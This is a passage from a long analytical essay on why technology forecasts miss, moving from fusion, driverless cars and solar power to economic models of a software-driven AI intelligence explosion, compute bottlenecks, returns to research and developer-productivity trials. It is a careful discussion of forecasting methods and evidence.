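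Dostert's forecast was therefore about fifty years early if free, rough translation satisfies it, and more than sixty if the quality has to match a professional's. But Bar-Hillel's forecasts failed as well. In 1960 he claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example, and he called a machine with encyclopedic knowledge "utterly chimerical". Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified people, even for scientific material. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had no hope at all for literature, yet literary texts turned out to be the easiest category in the 2025 competition. (The English one was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, so the comparison is a little unfair to him.)

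Bar-Hillel identified the obstacle correctly but wrongly thought it was permanent. He did not foresee that machines could learn much of the necessary knowledge from text, given enough text and computing power. The Georgetown team did not foresee this either, and thought IBM's room-sized computer was "overdesigned" for translation.

### Driverless cars

Around 2015 many people in the car and technology industries expected driverless cars by about 2020. In a 2015 talk Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford promised to sell large numbers of cars without steering wheels to taxi services by 2021, and John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides by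 then.

Engineers could already make a car follow a road, keep its distance and stop at lights. The remaining difficulty was the enormous variety of rare situations. The forecasters knew about this obstacle. In the same talk, Urmson described a Google car encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road.

Forecasters of self-driving cars could also have measured the barrier they had not named. California required companies to report how often a test driver had to take control. In the fourteen months to November 2015, Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in the state, and drivers took control 341 times for safety reasons or because the technology had failed, or about once every 1,200 miles. Google estimated from simulations that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of these cases, or about once every 33,000 miles. American drivers have a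 crash serious enough to report to the police about once every 500,000 miles.

Proving that the cars were safe was a separate problem, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out its size in April 2016, a few months before the Ford and Lyft forecasts. In the United States about 1.09 people then died in crashes for every 100 million miles of driving. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

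exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n).

A company that wanted 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving cars were at least as safe as human drivers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

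Rare situations did delay driverless cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was not watching the road. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Ford had closed its driverless-car venture in 2022.

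The Cruise accident was one of many rare situations that forecasters in 2015 could hardly have been expected to list individually. Companies could still have used their test records to estimate how often a new one would turn up, much as the Good–Turing estimate does. A situation that arises once in a million miles had only about a one in three chance of appearing during Google's 424,000 miles, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about twice a week. A forecaster could have known this from the test reports without thinking of any new examples, so rare situations as a category count as a named but underrated obstacle.

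How late driverless cars are depends on the forecast. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast of some driverless taxis by 2020 came true. By early 2026 it was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a handful of American metropolitan areas, and companies in China were running similar services. Waymo's rides are still far fewer than one in a thousand of the trips Americans make by car. Urmson's son must have been old enough to drive for about six years. The cars also still encounter new situations. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo had to suspend its service after many of its cars stopped in the street.

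### Solar power and unlisted enablers

Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake by predicting too little growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and was about nine times the projected figure by the end of 2024. The IEA repeatedly raised its projections, but for years they showed annual installations levelling off while actual installations kept rising.

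From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a large market. Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to supply it, and the price of panels fell by more than 90 per cent between 2009 and 2024. Cheaper panels then attracted buyers who needed no subsidy.

Researchers had known for years that the price of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent each time total production doubled. Total production grew from 23 gigawatts to about 2,200, which is 6.6 doublings, so this rule implied a price of 0.8⁶·⁶, or 23 per cent of the original. The actual price fell further, but a forecaster who had correctly guessed the growth in production would have predicted most of the fall. The difficulty was that lower prices also increase production, so a forecaster who expects one to change slowly will expect the same of the other.

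The IEA can also reply that its projections were scenarios, not forecasts. The main ones assumed that governments would add few new policies, but governments kept adding them. The projections were therefore conditional, like Chalmers's prediction, except that their condition excluded help from new policies rather than obstacles. Anyone who used the figures as unconditional forecasts would have underrated the enablers, even though they were listed.

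Fusion offers a better example of an unlisted enabler. In 1982 Fritz Wagner and his colleagues at a laboratory near Munich were heating plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, when the plasma suddenly began to hold its energy about twice as long. No theory had predicted this. Researchers elsewhere reproduced the effect, and ITER's designers rely on it. Fusion was still decades late because physicists needed several such improvements and got only some.

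An intelligence explosion could also benefit from surprises of this kind. Forecasts of it still need a reserve for unlisted obstacles, but a forecaster who only moves her dates later could end up too cautious, as the solar forecasters did.

### How many of the barriers were unnamed?

| Technology | Main barrier | Named before the forecast? | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Instabilities and fast heat loss | Yes, in 1949 and 1954 | At least 51 years late |
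| 10 GHz processors | Leakage current and heat | Yes, in 1974 | Not achieved |
| Machine translation | Ambiguity that requires knowledge of the world | Ambiguity in 1951, the need for knowledge perhaps only in 1960 | Achieved 50 to 65 years late |
| Driverless cars | Rare situations | Yes, by the forecasters themselves | Partly achieved, at least 6 years late for most uses |

At most one of the four main barriers was unlisted when the forecasters gave their dates, and it was a harder version of a problem they knew about. Information about the others was already in print, but the forecasters either had not seen it or expected to overcome the problem sooner. A larger reserve of time would have improved all four forecasts, as it would have improved those of Buehler's students, but so would a more realistic estimate for an obstacle already on the list.

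Three of the barriers delayed a technology, and one has so far prevented it. The exception is Intel's forecast, the narrowest, which specified faster clocks as the means; engineers found another way to get more computing. Forecasts of a general result, such as useful translation, left more ways to succeed eventually, although they still missed the date. A forecast that AI will reach superintelligence by one specified method within two years could be wrong about the method, the date, or both.

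If these four were a random sample of missed forecasts, Laplace's rule would put the share caused by an unlisted obstacle at 1/6 if the barrier to machine translation counts as named, and at 2/6 if it does not. Multiplying that share by Kahn and Wiener's rate of 55 misses in a hundred would give a reserve of about 0.09 or 0.18. But the sample is not random, and some of its biases raise these estimates while others lower them.

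All four cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often technologies meet serious barriers. In 1961 Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it with five months to spare. A sample of famous successes like this one would contain no fatal obstacles. Famous failures also tend to involve long delays, because people seldom talk about a technology that was eighteen months late.

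Relying on famous examples probably makes unlisted obstacles look rarer than they are. Fusion and machine translation attracted hundreds of capable people, including critics who published their doubts. Smaller projects have fewer people to anticipate problems, and those that fail may leave no record of why.

Hindsight has a similar effect. Someone who knows that leakage current ended the rise in clock speeds can find the paragraph in Dennard's paper that warned of it. An engineer reading in 1974 would have found it among many other warnings, some of which proved wrong. For years experts expected that manufacturers would be unable to use light to print features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre, but manufacturers later used it to print features many times smaller. A fairer count would list every obstacle named in the old documents before checking what happened.

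## How models of self-improving AI allow for what they leave out

Intel's forecast of 10 GHz processors depended on voltages continuing to fall. Models of self-improving AI make more of their assumptions explicit, because they use equations to describe how AI systems speed up research and how research produces better AI systems. But the equations cover only what the modellers thought to include, and a small omission can greatly change the result.

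### One slow task

Suppose AI speeds up all the work of AI research 100-fold. Research then runs 100 times faster. If a share f of the work stays at human speed, a project that used to take a year takes f + (1 − f)/100 years, and the gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/100).

| Share of work at human speed | Gain if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Gain if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Unlimited |
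| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 2% | 34 | 50 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |

A modeller could easily overlook a task that takes up two per cent of a researcher's time, or about ten minutes of an eight-hour day, because it hardly affects how fast people work today. Once AI does everything else 100 times faster, the same task takes up two-thirds of the remaining time, and a model that omits it overestimates the speed of research by a factor of three.

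But this kind of obstacle limits an explosion without necessarily preventing it. With a ninefold gain, researchers would make a year's progress in about six weeks, still fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition.

The formula also assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can often do less of whatever is slow. If people have to check results by hand, for example, a team can use cheap AI labour to decide which results are worth checking. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, no matter how plentiful the other is. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

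Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research capacity for the case where AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do a share 1 − α of the tasks. If L is the amount of human labour and σ is below 1, the ceiling is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If people do 2 per cent of the tasks and σ is close to 0, research capacity can reach 50 times L, as in the table. If σ is 0.5, it can reach 2,500 times L. So a forecaster who knew exactly which tasks her model had left out would still need a good estimate of σ to tell how much they mattered.

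### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the computing power used for research, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

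Here γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose the two weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and automation multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5, in which case no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu show that a software-driven explosion is possible if σ is above 1 and AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

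The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per researcher, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. This approach gives a σ of 2.58.

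Larger AI models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore make an explosion plausible or implausible depending on how one measures computing power.

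The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

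Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. A company that could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. AI systems could loosen the limit that the second version describes if they keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, though they report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

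### Returns to research effort

Even with plenty of computing power, progress could slow down because the easiest improvements come first. Chan and colleagues represent this with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research and their effective labour grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the return to research effort, r = λ/β, is above 1.

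Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they get by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the ninth about two weeks, and all nine take about 17 months. Their figure of a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half comes from this calculation. If λ were 0.8, progress would gradually slow, with each doubling taking about 16 per cent longer than the last.

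The data do not rule out the second possibility. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three fields include values below 1, and one of these runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

Historical estimates of r partly account for unlisted obstacles. Anything that slowed research during the period studied lowered the measured return, whether or not anyone had identified it, much as every past shock contributes to Farmer and Lafond's K. But the estimates would not reflect an obstacle that appears only when labour grows much faster than computing power, because in the past the two grew together.

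Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r may be too high for this reason. The error could be large enough to change whether a model predicts an explosion. When σ is 1 in Whitfill and Wu's model, increasing labour alone has only 1 − γ times the effect of increasing both inputs. If γ, the weight of computing power, were two-thirds, an r of 1.4 measured while both inputs grew would fall to about 0.47 once only labour could grow, which is too low for an explosion.

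### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not avoid this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

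Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It does not show that gains would stay large through many rounds of self-improvement.

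Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If a tenth of the steps in an algorithm cannot run any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most ten times faster. Some methods, such as search algorithms, may already be close to the best possible, and mines and factories take time to build. He thinks it unlikely that people or AI systems would overcome every major bottleneck, and his objection requires only one to remain.

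Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that returns to research diminish but argue that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome this. They base the claim on evidence of how much AI algorithms have improved in response to research effort. They also consider two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments require, and conclude that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway process without additional chips.

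One of Thorstad's own examples shows why diminishing returns alone do not rule out accelerating progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or roughly 21 times. Over the same period, the research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings of effort. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If the chips themselves had supplied that effort, in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated despite the huge fall in research productivity.

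That condition is doubtful, because part of the extra effort went into factories and equipment, which better software cannot quickly supply. More transistors also may not bring proportionately more intelligence. Thorstad cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. His argument about diminishing returns therefore depends on the size of r for systems that do research, which nobody has measured well.

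The bottleneck objection is harder to answer with data because it does not depend on any particular bottleneck, and Eth and Davidson can offer workarounds only for obstacles they know about. But Thorstad's reasoning doesn't establish that the remaining bottleneck would be serious. A limit of ten times today's speed would still allow very rapid progress, and a limit of a thousand times might not matter before superintelligence arrived.

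Models can also omit things that would speed up progress. Forethought, the organisation that published Eth and Davidson's work, later simulated the feedback with computing power held fixed. Companies would presumably keep buying chips during an intelligence explosion, so this assumption probably makes the simulated progress too slow.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, an economist, and eight co-authors set out to measure the feedback directly. They call it self-sustaining if better AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

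- the return to research, which is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated the last quantity at about 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a system scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

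To find the actual figure, the economists compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in the period between the two models, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive, which the economists think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

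They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. The recent figure could be much higher than the average of 9 per cent. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole development process. Changing only that figure would raise the return to research to ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the feedback is already strong enough to meet. But they also cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold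 a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

In a 2026 note for METR, the research organisation where both work, Cunningham and Whitfill call these estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is useful because it identifies what companies would need to measure, but treating the gap between 9 and 15 per cent as a safety margin would be a mistake.

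### Obstacles in the text but not in the equations

Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these models neglect the generation time, which is how long AI developers take to build a better system and put it to work on the next one. If this time stays fixed, software quality cannot go to infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. For example, if every round takes three months and doubles the quality of AI software, quality improves 256-fold in two years, but the growth rate stays the same.

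In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months, but they report that training runs can take three months or more. To keep to that schedule, companies would have to get more than one doubling out of a training run or improve existing systems without retraining them. Chan and colleagues mention the second option but say it is unclear how much it can achieve.

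They had already described slow training runs as a friction, and they also discuss limits on computing power and data. But they left all of these out of the equation behind their estimate of a year and a half, which in effect gives each a probability of zero. They attached the proviso about other bottlenecks because of these omissions.

Taken literally, the same equation would make software quality infinite after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in such infinities, and he treats them as a sign that something missing from the model must start to dominate before then. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and implied an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed long before then.

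*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI companies could scale up existing methods, discover new ones, combine many AI systems into large groups, or use AI to improve AI. The report discusses frictions that could slow progress on each route. The researchers expect growth to level off eventually, but say it is unknown when frictions will start to matter. They think developers may get past a shortage of high-quality training data fairly smoothly by training AI systems on data the systems generate themselves.

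Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. Chalmers and Thorstad had already discussed diminishing returns and limited resources, and Thorstad's bottlenecks cover most of the rest. Dawid and colleagues' reasoning implies that this repetition is some evidence that the list is nearly complete. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the groups had searched for obstacles independently, because Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors and the other groups read and cite much of the same work.

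### What forecasters add to their models

Some forecasters explicitly allow for what their models omit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In her draft report on "biological anchors", she considered six hypotheses about how much computing power they would need. One was based on the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and another on all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave the six hypotheses weights of 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 30 per cent, and did not assign the remaining 10 per cent to any of them.

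With these weights, the probability of transformative AI could not exceed 90 per cent at any date. But the remaining 10 per cent covered only the possibility that all six hypotheses about computing power were wrong. Cotra allowed separately for other omissions, both obstacles and enablers. She thought her model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because data, testing or regulation could still cause delays. She thought it probably underestimated the chance at distant dates, because researchers might by then have found an entirely different method.

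Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough. The main correction was therefore to her definition of "transformative". A larger allowance for obstacles would have made the forecast later.

The AI Futures Project has published both its models' results and its members' overall judgements. Its 2025 model gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he had not found. When the group released a new model in December 2025, its median for fully automated coding was late 2030 under his settings, but his own was mid-2032. His main reasons for the later date were unknown limitations and mistakes in the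 model, and possible data shortages, which the model did not include.

Lifland added about 30 per cent to the model's five-year estimate. Buehler's students added 43 per cent to their estimates when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, but their theses took 64 per cent longer than they had first estimated. Finishing a thesis is a very different task, so this doesn't show that Lifland added too little. The group later moved its forecast back towards 2027 after faster progress than it expected. New evidence can therefore quickly outweigh an adjustment of a year or two, though none of the forecast dates has arrived yet.

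A forecaster can convert a later median into a reserve, though the two are not the same. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance of automated coding by the end of 2030, and the forecaster's overall judgement is 40 per cent. She has kept back a fifth of the model's figure for things outside the model. Not all of this is for unlisted obstacles. Part of Lifland's adjustment was for a data shortage that he could name, and part was for errors that might have been in either direction.

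### Multiplying the steps

In a 2023 paper, Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer instead listed ten conditions for "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at a competitive cost. They estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the results.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 0.60 |
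| They find a way for AI systems to learn faster than people | 0.40 |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 0.16 |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 0.60 |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 0.46 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 0.70 |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 0.90 |
| Wars do not | 0.70 |
| Pandemics do not | 0.90 |
| Severe economic depressions do not | 0.95 |
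| All ten | 0.004 |

Only one of the ten probabilities is below 0.4, yet their product is less than 0.5 per cent. Even if all ten were 0.8, the product would be only about 11 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, had described this kind of argument in 2016 as the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thought it misleads people in three ways. They fail to update their beliefs fully on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded, they avoid probabilities close to 1, and they overlook other ways to reach the same result. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving him an even chance at each made the overall probability about 2 per cent. Trump won. (One such case proves little, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen.)

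Failing to update on the success of earlier steps can make a forecast much too low. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that advanced AI is easy to build, in which case each of five technical steps has a 0.9 chance of success. If it is hard to build, each has a 0.3 chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.48, and multiplying five of these gives about 0.03. But success at one step is evidence that advanced AI is easy to build, which makes success at the others more likely. The correct probability that all five succeed is about 0.18, roughly seven times as high.

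Sanders and Allyn-Feuer said that each probability assumed success at the earlier steps, so they did not overlook this. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement. The probability in the third row of their table assumes that researchers have already built AI that learns faster than people, and a forecaster who takes that seriously might expect them to find ways to make it cheap too.

The reluctance to use high probabilities fits Fox and Clemen's finding that people spread probability too evenly. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten steps has a 0.95 chance of success, but gives a weight of 0.3 to an even split between success and failure. She states 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.815, for each step. The chance that all ten steps succeed should be 0.60, but multiplying her stated figures gives 0.13.

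Evidence since 2023 also suggests that the factor for running costs was too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day's work by an AI researcher takes about 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, that costs $15, or less than $2 an hour. Even ten times as many would cost about $19 an hour. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, which they may not. Raising the factor from 0.16 to 0.9 increases the overall probability from 0.4 per cent to about 2 per cent.

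That is still a low probability, but a software-driven explosion would not need all ten conditions. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer required robots because their definition of AGI included physical work. The software-driven explosion that Chan and colleagues describe could begin without cheap robots or an enormous increase in chip production. Removing those two conditions as well raises the figure to about 8 per cent. Genewein and colleagues' four routes to superintelligence are another reason to raise it, because an obstacle that blocks one route might not block the others. If each route had an independent 0.4 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.87. The real figure would be lower, because all four depend on chips, electricity and political permission.

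Yudkowsky's criticism therefore gives good reasons to distrust the estimate of less than 1 per cent, but it does not show that the probability of an explosion is high. If an outcome requires ten separate things to happen, it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who thinks Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's factors are too low still has to say what they should be, and the list at least makes it easy to see which factors people disagree about.

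Multiplying the probabilities of the named steps makes no allowance for unlisted obstacles, so in principle the product should be lower still. But a forecaster who lowered each probability because "something could go wrong" has already made part of that allowance, and would count it twice if she also reduced the final figure. She can avoid this by estimating each step as though nothing unlisted could interfere, then making a single allowance at the end.

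## Which obstacles appeared in AI development in 2025 and 2026?

In August 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI published a list of what might slow AI down, and in April 2025 the AI 2027 forecasters included their own list in their background papers. Comparing these lists with events up to December 2026 is fairer than searching old papers for warnings, because nobody can add to the lists with hindsight.

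### What the forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four limits on how long companies could keep quadrupling the computing power of their largest training runs every year. Epoch's researchers expected electric power to run short first, and then chips. The tightest points in chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. The researchers were least sure about training data. They thought the fourth limit, the minimum time a model needs to process each batch of data (latency), was still distant. They concluded that in 2030 a company could probably still train a model with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4.

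They also described the causes of the power limit. Connecting a new power station to the American grid took about five years, building a transmission line about ten, and getting a transformer delivered up to two. They asked mainly what was technically feasible and left open whether companies would want to spend the money. In their main text, they did not consider that a company might choose to stop training.

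In *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, Dean (2025) also expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to hold back chip production. But he projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, looked at missing abilities instead. They forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. They listed what AI systems would still lack after mastering a standard set of AI research tasks, such as the ability to work in very large codebases or without constant feedback. They then estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The last entry, "other task difficulty gaps", accounts for "unknown unknowns". Lifland's median for it was 5.5 months and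 Jurkovic's was 3, while two professional forecasters gave a combined figure of 14.7.

This entry allows for unlisted gaps by adding time instead of assigning a probability. It makes up 13 per cent of the sum of Lifland's medians for all the gaps, 9 per cent of Jurkovic's and 20 per cent of the professionals'. A critic argues in *Comments on AI 2027* that such lists have a poor record, because people misjudge what a task requires and discover more gaps once AI systems have closed the first ones. If the critic is right, even 20 per cent may be too little.

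The entry also covers only abilities. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed there would be no catastrophe such as a pandemic, no significant supply disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. Their model's dates are therefore conditional on these assumptions, although they also gave overall forecasts that took some outside events into account.

### Shortages of memory and power

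Both lists correctly included memory as an obstacle. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers noted that manufacturers had almost sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026 and were making more partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. By late 2025, ordinary memory was scarce too. That October, the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output, and in December its American rival Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers.

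Power also ran short in places. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was now short of powered buildings rather than chips, and had chips in storage that it could not plug in.

Neither shortage visibly slowed growth in the total supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean's projections, which already allowed for the bottleneck, implied that chip output would grow between 2.2-fold and 2.4-fold a year, so actual growth slightly exceeded the forecast. Supply might have grown faster without the shortages. The shortages did affect people buying phones and computers, who had to compete with AI companies for memory.

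Data centres have also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest one operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts. The 2024 study projected sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, so the largest site was just below the bottom of that range four years early.

### Experienced developers who became slower

An intelligence explosion driven by software requires AI to make researchers and engineers more productive. In early 2025 most people assumed that it already did. METR tested that assumption in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

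Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects. On average, they had worked on these projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code. Before each task, a developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools for it.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Among outside experts, 34 economists had predicted an average saving of 39 per cent, and 54 machine-learning researchers had predicted 38 per cent.

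The developers predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, but they wrongly expected AI to help. After the trial, they still believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Later claims of large gains therefore deserve some suspicion when they rest on engineers' own estimates.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism, their deep knowledge of the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI tools' unreliability, and the tools' lack of access to knowledge the developers had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

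Lifland and Jurkovic's list, published three months before the results, included difficulty with large codebases, so this weakness was a named obstacle. But even people who knew about it would probably not have predicted that it could outweigh all the benefits of the tools, so it was also underrated.

The slowdown may not have lasted long. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

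These figures are probably too low, because developers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. It thinks AI tools were probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

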